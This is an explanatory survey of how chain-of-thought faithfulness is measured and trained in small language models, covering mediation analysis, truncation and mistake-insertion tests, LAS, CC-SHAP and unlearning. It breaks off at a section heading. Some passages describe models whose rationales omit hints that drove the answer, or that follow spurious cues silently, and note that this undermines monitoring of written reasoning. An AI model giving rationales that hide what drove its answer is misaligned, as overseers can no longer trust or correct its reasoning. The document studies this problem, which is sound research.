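# Training small language models to reason correctly and to use their reasoning: counterfactual and causal preference objectives

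## What it means for a rationale to be correct and to be used

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A small language model has up to about 10 billion, few enough to run on a single graphics card.

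Language models often do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers call these steps the model's rationale, or chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for its perimeter, a typical model writes that it needs the hypotenuse, works this out as 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

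A rationale is incorrect if it contains a false fact, an arithmetic error or a step that does not follow. The model does not use a rationale if it would have given the same answer whatever the rationale contained. A reader who knows the subject can catch errors in a rationale, but cannot tell from the text whether the model used it.

### Where a small model's rationales come from

Small models mostly learn to reason by training to copy rationales that a large model writes. This method is called distillation; the large model is the teacher and the small model is the student. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) describes distillation as the main approach for giving small models the long reasoning of strong ones.

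*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the usual distillation method. A teacher model receives questions with known answers and writes a rationale and an answer for each. Researchers discard the examples the teacher answered incorrectly, then train the student to reproduce the remaining rationales and answers together. They do this to cut costs, since written reasoning makes outputs long and a large model is expensive to run. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason, taken from earlier work: distillation can bring new knowledge into a weak model, while reinforcement learning only helps the model use knowledge it already has.

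Kajitsuka and colleagues compared distilled students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with the same models before distillation. On five mathematics benchmarks, most of the students scored lower after distillation. On 15 other tasks, where the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 percentage points on average, distillation raised scores in most configurations. The researchers leave the cause of the losses open.

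The recipe filters rationales only by whether the answer is correct, so it keeps a rationale that contains a false statement as long as the answer is right. The student also learns the rationale and the answer as a single sequence, with the question still in its context, so training does not require it to derive the answer from the rationale.

### Correct, faithful and plausible

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) uses the yes/no question "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" from StrategyQA, a dataset whose questions each require several facts. The expected answer is no. A rationale is correct if its statements are true and support the right answer. For this question, a correct rationale could be that Poseidon is the Greek god of the sea and Vulcan is the Roman god of fire and the forge, so they differ. A wrong rationale might claim that Vulcan was the Roman god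 of the sea and conclude that the two are alike.

A rationale is faithful if the model's answer depends on it. One can test this by replacing the rationale with a counterfactual one, which supports the opposite answer to the same question, and checking whether the model's answer changes. The model may use or ignore each of the two rationales, which gives four cases.

| Rationale | What the model does with it | Answer | Answer after the swap |
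|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (sea god, fire god) | uses it | no | yes |
| Correct (sea god, fire god) | ignores it | no | no |
| Wrong (two sea gods) | uses it | yes | no |
| Wrong (two sea gods) | ignores it | no | no |

When the rationale is correct, a model that uses it and a model that ignores it produce the same text, so only the swap can distinguish them. The model that ignores its rationale may have memorized the answer from its training data, or it may have learned that the answer to questions of the form "is X similar to Y" is usually no. This does no harm on this question, but on a question where memory fails, the good rationale it writes will not affect its answer.

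The model that bases its answer on its own false sentence about Vulcan answers wrongly, but its rationale is still faithful. Barez and colleagues likewise do not strictly require a faithful rationale to be logically sound, because the model's own reasoning may be flawed. The wrong answer about Vulcan is fairly easy to repair, since the false sentence is what needs fixing. The model that writes the false sentence and then answers no is harder to deal with, because an accuracy score counts its answer as correct.

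Correct answers after incorrect rationales can be common. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, a large model, add six-digit and nine-digit numbers. More than 60% of its incorrect rationales were followed by correct sums, as were 74% of GPT-4's. Addition was the extreme case, and they found no mismatch between rationale and answer for either model in a sample of 200 answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

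Researchers define "faithful" differently. Paul and colleagues define it as how reliably a model uses its reasoning steps to arrive at a correct answer, so their definition includes correctness. Under this definition, the model misled by its own false sentence would not count as faithful. It seems better to treat correctness and use as separate properties, because a training method may fix one without changing the other.

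A plausible rationale convinces a human reader, which is different from being correct or being used by the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the standard distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. The false rationale about Vulcan will convince a reader who has forgotten the Roman gods, and a correct rationale that the model doesn't use will convince almost everybody. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of wrong answers, but they would learn nothing about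 how the model decided.

### The causal picture

In a diagram of how a model answers a question, one arrow runs from the question to the rationale, a second from the rationale to the answer, and a third straight from the question to the answer. The third arrow is a shortcut that bypasses the rationale. It exists because a language model can use all the preceding text as it writes its answer, including both the question and the rationale.

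Paul and colleagues show how to tell the routes apart by changing one word. Replacing Vulcan with Neptune, the Roman sea god, changes the right answer to yes. The first test gives the model the original question about Vulcan with the rationale written for Neptune. If the model's answer switches to yes, the rationale caused the change, and the size of that shift is the indirect effect. The second test gives the model the question about Neptune with the rationale written for Vulcan. If the answer still switches to yes, the change came through the shortcut, which is the direct effect.

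How much a model's answer depends on its rationale varies greatly by task. GPT-3.5's answers depended on its rationales in word problems but mostly did not in addition. When Bao and colleagues replaced the numbers in the rationales with random digits, accuracy on the word problems fell from 74% to 2%. Accuracy on addition went from 78% to 76%, which was not a statistically significant change.

### Dependence and disclosure

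The swap test establishes dependence, meaning that the answer changes when the rationale does. Many authors also want the rationale to disclose what drove the answer. Barez and colleagues ask for both, under the names causal dependence and completeness. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) point out in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* that a rationale can be necessary to the answer and still omit information from the prompt that influenced the answer.

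Suppose the question about Poseidon opens with "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is yes." The model writes that Poseidon and Vulcan were both major gods with temples and worshippers, concludes that they are similar, and answers yes, without mentioning the professor. If we then remove the professor's opinion from the question but keep the rationale, and the model still answers yes, the answer depends on the rationale, even though the rationale doesn't mention the opinion that led the model to write it.

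Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran essentially this experiment on three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using StrategyQA and two other question sets. Where a hint changed the answer, their automatic judge found no mention of the hint in at least 80% of rationales. This figure is rough, because the judge missed many mentions and reported others that were not there. They then took rationales that the professor's hint had influenced but that did not mention it, and placed them after the question with the hint removed. The probability of the hinted answer rose for every model on every question set. These rationales therefore carried some of the hint's effect, but not all of it. For gemma-3-4b-it, the hint's direct effect was larger than its indirect effect through the rationale on two of the three sets.

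Zaman and Srivastava conclude that silence about a hint does not prove a rationale unfaithful. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains dangerous. The disagreement is partly about what rationales are for. Catching hidden influences requires a rationale that discloses them, while improving answers through better reasoning requires answers that depend on the rationale. From here on, "faithful" on its own means that the answer depends on the rationale.

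### Why it matters whether a model uses its rationale

It matters whether a model uses its rationale partly because readers who find a rationale sound tend to trust the answer. That trust is misplaced if the model reached the answer some other way. Jia and colleagues make the same point about monitoring, which they consider useful only if the written reasoning reflects the computation behind the answer.

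Another reason to care whether a model uses its rationale is that people may rely on the rationale to find errors. Barez and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a cyclist, misclassifies it as a static sign, and gives the rationale that there are no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe the rationale will look for the wrong fault. Correcting a model's rationales, including through training, also helps only if the model uses them. When Bao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 correct reasoning for the word problems, its accuracy rose from 74% to 100%. For addition, correct reasoning made almost no difference (77% against 78%).

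Spurious cues are features of the prompt that have no bearing on the right answer. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Turpin and others put the correct option in the same position in every multiple-choice example. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position, which lowered their accuracy by up to 36%, and their rationales never mentioned the pattern. A model that answers only from its rationale should resist a cue that bypasses the rationale, but it is less protected against one that can influence the rationale itself, such as the professor's opinion.

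### Imitation, preference and reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student to imitate the teacher. Given a question, training adjusts the student's parameters to make each token of the teacher's rationale and answer more probable. Most distillation works this way. Because the student sees only examples to copy, SFT doesn't directly teach it what separates a correct rationale from a nearly correct one.

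Training a model to imitate another model's reasoning can raise its accuracy without making its answers depend more on its own rationales. Fu and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, which is larger than the small models considered here. One was tuned to follow instructions, and the other was distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version averaged 84% accuracy and the instruction-tuned version 76%. But each version had only three of six tasks on which its answers both depended on the written reasoning and withstood a misleading suggestion in the prompt.

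A preference pair adds the missing contrast by providing two texts for the same question, with the better one labeled. In the Poseidon example, the pair could be the correct rationale and the one that describes Vulcan as a sea god. Training raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this directly from the pairs, without a separate model to score the texts.

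The effect of preference training depends on what the preference pairs teach. Bao and colleagues tested Mistral-7B as a base model, after SFT, and after DPO meant to make it a better general assistant. Altering the rationale shifted the base model's accuracy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 18 after SFT and 14 after DPO. This general-purpose preference training did not strengthen the model's use of its reasoning and may have weakened it.

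In reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, and a scoring rule assigns each a reward, often 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of *G* responses to the same question and compares them with one another. The advantage of response *i* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

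$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all the rewards are equal, every response has an advantage of zero and the group provides no training signal. Suppose the model samples four responses about Poseidon that match the four cases above. Their mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

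| Response | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rationale, used | no | 1 | +0.58 |
| Correct rationale, ignored | no | 1 | +0.58 |
| Wrong rationale, used | yes | 0 | −1.73 |
| Wrong rationale, ignored | no | 1 | +0.58 |

When an answer is correct, a reward based only on that answer reinforces a false rationale that the model ignored as much as a true one that it used. Even so, Fu and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, which was trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, met their standard on five of the six tasks, while the distilled model of the same size met it on three. Perhaps good reasoning leads to correct answers more often over many harder questions, so the reward reinforces it more in the long run, but six tasks and two models with different training histories are not enough to establish this.

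In their method FRODO, Paul and colleagues address correctness and use separately, with a small model for each. One model learns from preference pairs to write a correct rationale, and the other learns to base its answer on that rationale.

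## How to measure whether an answer depends on its rationale

Paul and colleagues use causal mediation analysis to measure the question's direct effect on the answer and its indirect effect through the rationale, which is the mediator.

### Direct and indirect effects

Let $X_0$ be the original question and $R_0$ its rationale, and let $X_1$ be the altered question and $R_1$ its rationale. The model answers under three combinations of question and rationale. In each outcome $Y$, the first subscript indicates the question and the second the rationale.

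| Outcome | Question | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| $Y_{00}$ | Is Poseidon similar to Vulcan? | sea god and fire god (written for Vulcan) |
| $Y_{01}$ | Is Poseidon similar to Vulcan? | two sea gods (written for Neptune) |
| $Y_{10}$ | Is Poseidon similar to Neptune? | sea god and fire god (written for Vulcan) |

The indirect effect (IE) is the accuracy lost when only the rationale changes. The direct effect (DE) is the accuracy lost when only the question changes:

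$$\mathrm{IE} = \operatorname{Avg}[\mathrm{Acc}(Y_{00}) - \mathrm{Acc}(Y_{01})] \qquad \mathrm{DE} = \operatorname{Avg}[\mathrm{Acc}(Y_{00}) - \mathrm{Acc}(Y_{10})]$$

All three outcomes must be scored against the correct answer to the original question. If the new question's answer were used instead, a model that followed the new question would be scored as correct, and its measured direct effect would be low when it should be high.

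Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with the original question and rationale. Replacing only the rationale with the other question's lowers accuracy to 50%, so the indirect effect is 30 percentage points. Replacing only the question leaves the model giving the original answer 70% of the time, so the direct effect is 10 points. This model's answers depend more on the rationale than on the question.

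The indirect effect measures the net change in accuracy, not the share of answers that changed. An effect of 30 points could mean that 40% of the answers went from right to wrong while 10% went from wrong to right. Because it is based on accuracy, the indirect effect also depends on how good the rationales are. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions, always follows its own rationale, and writes rationales that support the right answer only half the time. It is right half the time both before and after the swap, so its indirect effect is zero even though every answer depends on the rationale. This dependence on rationale quality fits Paul and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, which includes correctness.

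Copying causes the opposite error, overstating how much the answer depends on the reasoning. Rationales often end by stating an answer, and a model that copies that answer will have a high indirect effect even if it ignores every earlier step. Paul and colleagues noticed this in models trained in the ordinary way on multiple-choice questions, where the reference rationales often contain the answer.

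*Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses a stricter score for cases where the mediator is a structure from which a fixed program *C* can compute the decision. For each case, the model produces a structure $m$ and a decision $y$. The researchers then replace the structure with an edited one, $m'$, and record the new decision, $y'$. The score is the share of cases in which the decision matches the structure both times:

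$$F_{\mathrm{Strong}} = P\big(y = C(m) \ \text{and}\ y' = C(m')\big)$$

If the edit confuses a model into giving an unrelated wrong answer, that answer would add to the indirect effect, but it does not count here. The first condition alone is weak evidence, since a model can use a shortcut to reach the same decision that its structure implies. The drawback is that ordinary written reasoning seldom comes with a program that can compute what it implies.

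### Natural and controlled effects

Paul and colleagues measured natural effects with rationales that the tested model wrote itself, and controlled effects with rationales from GPT-4. They used controlled effects for models below 20 billion parameters because, in their experience, only models above 100 billion wrote coherent reasoning without being shown examples. That limit no longer holds. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored rationales that models of 4 to 8 billion parameters had written themselves.

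Controlled effects let researchers compare many models on the same text, but they measure how a model responds to reasoning it did not write. Natural and controlled effects can differ widely. On StrategyQA, Llama-2-70B had a natural indirect effect of 12.1 points and a controlled one of 24.1, while ChatGPT's were 15.3 and 2.6. GPT-4's rationales were also sometimes wrong. Paul and colleagues checked them by hand and found that 94% were correct on StrategyQA, 82% on GSM8K and 65% on Causal Understanding, a set of questions about cause and effect.

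### The twelve-model study

Paul and colleagues measured these effects in twelve models, on 500 questions from StrategyQA, 300 from GSM8K and 175 from Causal Understanding. GPT-4 wrote altered questions with a different right answer for StrategyQA and Causal Understanding, and a program replaced the numbers in the GSM8K problems. The researchers removed invalid or poor examples by hand. All twelve models are now old, so the results are mainly useful for showing how the measure behaves.

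The natural effects, in percentage points, were:

| Task | Model | Accuracy (%) | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | ChatGPT | 69.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4 | 93.5 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K | ChatGPT | 70.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4 | 81.1 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal Understanding | ChatGPT | 58.8 | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| Causal Understanding | GPT-4 | 72.5 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

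GPT-4 had a larger indirect effect than ChatGPT on StrategyQA and Causal Understanding, but a much smaller one on GSM8K. Paul and colleagues found that on GSM8K, GPT-4 often treated the altered steps as wrong and then reasoned correctly, which lowered its score. An altered GSM8K rationale contains numbers that do not match the problem, so a careful solver has good reason to reject it. ChatGPT may have scored higher partly because it failed to notice the mismatch. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of error correction should count against a model.

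The controlled effects cover more models. Each cell below gives the indirect effect and then the direct effect, for seven of the twelve.

| Model | StrategyQA | GSM8K | Causal Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.5 / 25.0 | 27.5 / 8.5 | 2.3 / 1.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 8.4 / 30.5 | 1.4 / 36.7 | −2.3 / 8.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2 / 17.9 | 25.1 / 3.8 | 2.3 / 0.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 31.6 / 31.9 | 35.5 / 4.7 | 7.4 / 8.0 |
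| Stable Vicuna-13B | 3.5 / 2.5 | 45.1 / 2.4 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
| ChatGPT | 2.6 / 13.6 | 57.8 / 16.6 | 4.6 / 10.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 26.6 / 30.6 | 57.2 / 5.2 | 8.0 / 5.1 |

Llama-2-7B-Chat is a version of Llama-2-7B tuned for conversation with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. On GSM8K, the base model's answers depended mostly on the rationale, while the chat version's depended almost entirely on the question. Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage faithful reasoning. The StrategyQA results support this more than the GSM8K results do. All three RLHF models in the table had small indirect effects on StrategyQA, but two of them, Stable Vicuna and ChatGPT, had large ones on GSM8K. Mistral-Instruct-7B, which learned from examples of instructions and good responses, had a larger indirect effect than its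 base model on all three tasks.

The small effects on Causal Understanding are weak evidence about whether models use rationales. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters answered these questions at close to chance, so their accuracy could not fall much.

Paul and colleagues write that larger models have stronger indirect effects, but also that more capable models can have weaker ones. They base the claim about size on a comparison of Llama-2-7B with Llama-3-70B, a later-generation model, so other changes between the generations could explain the gain. Llama-2-70B would be a fairer comparison, and its controlled indirect effect on StrategyQA was 24.1, about the same as Llama-2-7B's 24.5. Even the Llama-3 gain on that task is doubtful, because the paper reports Llama-3-70B's controlled indirect effect as 26.6 in one table and 23.1 in another. The claim about capability seems to rest on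 GPT-4 scoring below ChatGPT on GSM8K, where error correction lowered GPT-4's score. Neither comparison shows how size alone affects a model's use of its rationale.

The indirect effect also varied with the number of reasoning steps in the GSM8K problems. For Llama-3-70B, it fell from 67 points on two-step problems to 38 on six-step problems and zero on seven-step problems. ChatGPT's effect was less regular, at 66 points for two steps, 61 for four and 21 for six. The set of 300 problems probably contains few of the longest ones, so the results for those are weak evidence.

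Zaman and Srivastava's hint experiment on newer small models is also a mediation analysis, but the cause is the hint rather than a changed question. Most of the other measures keep the question the same and alter the rationale or the model itself.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the rationale

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed four tests that change only the rationale, each meant to rule out one way a rationale could be unfaithful. They ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF, using eight multiple-choice tasks and 100 sampled rationales per question. The rationales averaged four sentences.

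**Early answering** cuts the rationale off after each sentence and prompts the model for an answer at that point. The matching rate is how often this answer is the same as the one the model gives after the full rationale. If the answers match from the start, the model had settled on its answer before it wrote the rationale, so the rationale is post hoc. Lanham and colleagues plot the matching rate against the share of the rationale provided and report the area over the curve. An area of zero means that cutting the rationale never changed the answer, and a larger area means that the answer depends more on the rationale.

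**Adding mistakes** replaces one sentence of the rationale with a version that contains an error, then has the model write the rest. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the 24% is changed to 20%, the model calculates 6%, finds no such option, and picks 4.67%. The score is again how often the final answer stays the same.

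The two tests ranked the tasks in nearly the same order. Here are five of the eight tasks, with the gain in accuracy from writing a rationale.

| Task | Early answering (area) | Adding mistakes (area) | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | +2.7 |
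| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

The rationale changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the school science tasks. Answers can also depend on the rationale without becoming much more accurate. LogiQA was second only to AQuA in how much its answers depended on the rationale, yet accuracy rose by only one point.

Early answering can miss a model's use of its rationale. If the first two sentences of a four-sentence rationale settle the question, the answer stops changing halfway, and the remaining sentences look post hoc although the model relied on the first two. A capable model may also infer the missing steps. Adding mistakes has a similar weakness, because the model may correct the mistake as it continues the rationale. Some of the inserted sentences are also not mistaken. Lanham and colleagues judged that at least 80% of them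 contained plausible mistakes, so up to 20% may not have tested whether the answer depends on the rationale.

**Filler tokens** test whether rationales help by giving the model more computation before it answers. A model does some computation for every token, so a long rationale adds computation whatever the text contains. Lanham and colleagues replaced the rationale with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest rationale sampled for the question. Accuracy was no higher than when the model answered directly, and on some tasks it fell slightly. Extra computation alone therefore does not explain the benefit for this model. The result is less informative about what a model might compute while it writes real sentences, because this model had not been trained to use dots.

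**Paraphrasing** tests whether the rationale's wording carries information that a human reader would miss. Another model rewords the beginning of the rationale without seeing the question, and the tested model continues from there. Accuracy should drop if the benefit came from particular word choices, but it stayed close to its original level on almost all tasks. A model that ignores its rationale will also pass this test, so a good score is informative only if other evidence shows that the answer depends on the rationale.

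Current work on small models still uses these four tests but scores them more finely. Sun and colleagues applied them to Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. If an inserted mistake lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the answer, the original scoring records no effect and theirs records 0.3. They count a large drop as a sign of faithfulness in every test except paraphrasing, where the answer should stay the same. Lanham and colleagues used the filler test to look for a gain from the dots, while Sun and colleagues use it to look for a loss from removing the reasoning.

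### Model size in the tests of Lanham and colleagues

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model's answer after writing a rationale differed from its direct answer. This is early answering with the whole rationale removed, and it needs far less compute than the full tests. A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than every other size, including smaller ones, on six.

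Their explanation for the fall in dependence above 13 billion parameters is that a larger model can often answer confidently without a rationale, so the rationale has little effect on its answer. They also had models add lists of 2 to 16 numbers, which let them control the difficulty. Larger models again depended less on the rationale, and every model depended on it less when the sums were easier. They suspect that models below 13 billion parameters could not yet use a rationale, because writing one improved their accuracy little or not at all.

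The 13-billion figure applies to one family of models from 2023. Small models have improved a great deal since then, but how much a model uses its rationale should still depend on how hard the questions are relative to its ability. A rationale is most useful to a small model on questions that it can solve in steps but not directly. If the model can already answer the test questions directly, any rationale will look unused.

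A model's training also affects how much it depends on its rationale, though the evidence on distillation is mixed. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, report that distilled reasoning models rely heavily on their rationales in analytical and commonsense tasks, while instruction-tuned models often use them to justify answers they have already reached. Fu and colleagues compared two 32-billion-parameter models and found that the distilled one did not rely more on its rationale.

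### Measures that leave the rationale intact

LAS, short for leakage-adjusted simulatability, measures whether a rationale helps somebody else predict the model's answer. Paul and colleagues take it from work by Hase and others in 2020. The somebody else is a second model, called the simulator. It tries to predict the answer *a′* that the tested model gave, right or wrong, once from the question *q* alone and once from the question with the rationale *r*:

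$$\mathrm{LAS} = \mathrm{Acc}(qr \to a') - \mathrm{Acc}(q \to a')$$

If the simulator predicts 60% of the answers from the questions alone and 75% with the rationales added, the score is 15 points. Paul and colleagues used a fine-tuned T5-large (770 million parameters) as the simulator.

A high LAS score shows that the rationale and the answer are associated, but not that the rationale produced the answer. A model that first settles on "no" and then writes a convincing argument for it will score well. A rationale that simply ends with the answer will also score well. This is the "leakage" in the name, and the formula as Paul and colleagues give it does not correct for it. LAS can therefore support a claim that rationales are informative about a model's answers, but showing that answers depend on rationales requires an intervention.

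CC-SHAP, which Sun and colleagues take from Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), measures how similarly the parts of the question contribute to the answer and to the rationale. It uses Shapley values, which measure a token's contribution by averaging how much the output changes when that token is added to different subsets of the others. The score is the cosine similarity between the list of contributions to the answer and the list of contributions to the rationale. It is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed.

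For example, the question about the gods contains the words "similar", "Poseidon" and "Vulcan". If their contributions to the rationale are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and their contributions to the answer are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the similarity between the two sets is 0.98. If the model instead answers no mainly because of the word "similar", with contributions to the answer of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the similarity falls to 0.16. This would reveal a model that has learned to answer no to every question of the form "is X similar to Y".

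But the same words can influence the answer and the rationale by separate routes. A model that remembers the answer about Poseidon and Vulcan and also writes a good rationale could score close to 1 without using the rationale. CC-SHAP is also very slow to compute, so Sun and colleagues used it to evaluate models but not as a training target. They also report that Parcalabescu and Frank compared several such measures and found that they often gave different results for the same rationales. Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that these measures test whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model reached its answer.

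### Removing the knowledge behind a step

All the tests so far leave the model's parameters unchanged. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue that deleting a sentence from the text does not delete the knowledge from the model. If the sentence about Vulcan being the god of fire is deleted, that fact may still be in the parameters, and the model may still use it. They say the earlier tests measure contextual faithfulness, and they instead measure parametric faithfulness by removing the knowledge from the parameters.

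Tutek and colleagues have the model answer each question with and without a rationale, and keep only the questions where the two answers agree. They split each rationale into sentences and, for each sentence, train a separate copy of the model to make that sentence less probable. The training uses negative preference optimization, a relative of DPO that needs only a rejected text. It changes only one matrix in each layer, in a part of the network that earlier studies found to store facts. It targets only content words such as nouns, verbs and numbers, so that the model can still write reasoning. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original model on unrelated sentences.

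Each altered copy then answers the question without a rationale. If any copy gives a different answer, the whole rationale counts as faithful. A softer version scores each step by how much unlearning it lowers the probability of the original answer.

The test is worthless if unlearning breaks the model, so Tutek and colleagues also checked for damage. For Llama-3-8B, unlearning lowered the probability of the target sentence by 21% to 48%, depending on the dataset. On 20 other questions from the same dataset, at least 95% of the answers stayed the same. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, fell from 63.9% to 63.8%.

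An earlier version of *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) tested four models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters on four multiple-choice datasets; the published version uses five datasets. In the earlier version, unlearning a step changed the answer to between 22% and 71% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset. It changed more answers than inserting a mistake did in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3-8B on OpenBookQA, unlearning changed 44% of answers and inserting a mistake changed 18%. The largest exception was Phi-3 on StrategyQA, where unlearning changed 22% and inserting a mistake changed 50%.

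In cases where unlearning had changed the model's answer both with and without a rationale, GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, classified 67% to 94% of the new rationales as supporting a different answer than the old ones. A step's effect on the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with human ratings of how well the step supported the answer, which fits the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations.

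Tutek and colleagues regard their score as a lower bound, because a faithful rationale would fail the test if unlearning did not remove the knowledge or if the model had a second valid route to the same answer. This argument assumes that when an answer does change, it changes because the model lost the knowledge in the step. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*. They repeated the procedure on Llama-3-8B, but unlearned either an irrelevant sentence of similar length or the original sentence with its words shuffled. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the answer changed.

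| Dataset | Original step | Irrelevant sentence | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 40.6 | 22.3 | 27.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.1 | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| Sports | 26.9 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| StrategyQA | 34.4 | 25.3 | 23.1 |
| Average | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 |

In one example, a model is asked which object refracts light and picks eyeglasses. Unlearning the sentence about eyeglasses changes the answer, but so does unlearning a sentence about how long something takes to decompose. On average, more than half of the measured effect appeared even when the unlearned sentence was unrelated to the question.

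The checks for damage did not catch this, perhaps partly because of how the score is calculated. A rationale counts as faithful if *any* of its steps changes the answer, so each extra step adds a chance of an accidental change. If each altered copy leaves 97% of unrelated answers intact and accidental changes are independent, a five-step rationale has a 14% chance of at least one (1 − 0.97⁵). Mitsuhashi and colleagues did find that scores rose with the number of steps, for both real and irrelevant steps. Sun and colleagues use the proportion of steps that change the answer, which should keep scores from rising with length but does not prevent accidental changes.

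Subtracting the irrelevant-sentence score leaves 14 points for Llama-3-8B. Mitsuhashi and colleagues do not claim that this difference is the true value, because unlearning some sentences disturbs the parameters more than unlearning others. They found that much of the 3-billion-parameter model's high score came from the side effects of unlearning, and that the corrected score was much smaller for the 70-billion-parameter model. This may be because larger models have more alternative routes to an answer, but that is untested. An unlearning score without the irrelevant-sentence control probably overstates how faithful a small model is.

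Even with a perfect unlearning method, parametric faithfulness would differ from the dependence the swap test measures. Suppose a model remembers that Vulcan is the god of fire, answers "no" directly from that memory, and also writes the fact in its rationale. Swapping the rationale does not change the answer, so the swap test shows no dependence. Unlearning the fact does change the answer, so the rationale counts as parametrically faithful. The rationale accurately describes what the model knows, but the model did not need to write it to reach its answer.

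### Which questions enter the score

Requiring the two answers to agree removes every question on which writing the rationale changed the answer, and those are the questions on which the model most clearly used it. Tutek and colleagues accept this because they can assume that the model reasons the same way with and without the text only when the answers agree. Their method therefore provides little evidence about problems that a small model can solve only by writing out the steps. They also avoided arithmetic, because it is harder to unlearn than facts.

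Other researchers score only the questions that the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, work out how much this changes the result. Let *C* be 1 if the original answer is correct, and let *A* be 1 if the answer changes as it should after an edit to the reasoning. The score on correct answers minus the score on all answers is then

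$$\Delta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C = 1)}$$

The covariance in the numerator is positive if the model follows edits more often on questions it gets right. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and follows the edit on 64 of those, but on only 6 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its score is 80% on the questions it gets right and 70% on all 100 questions. The covariance is 0.64 − 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.08, and dividing by 0.80 gives the 10-point gap between the two scores.

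Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic problems for which a program could compute the right answer after any edit. The gap was positive for all four models they tested, and was 7.4 points over 1,000 problems for the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 43% of that 7.4-point gap. Pan and Pan leave the rest unexplained. They recommend scoring every answer, right or wrong, wherever the effect of the edit can be checked.

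Measuring faithfulness only on correctly answered questions is a bigger problem when researchers compare a model before and after training. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, the score covers a different set of questions after training, so measured faithfulness could rise or fall even if the model's use of its rationale had not changed on any question.

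## Training a small model to write correct rationales

Plain distillation filters the teacher's rationales only by whether the answer is right, so some poor rationales get into the training data and the student learns to copy them.

### What the answer filter misses

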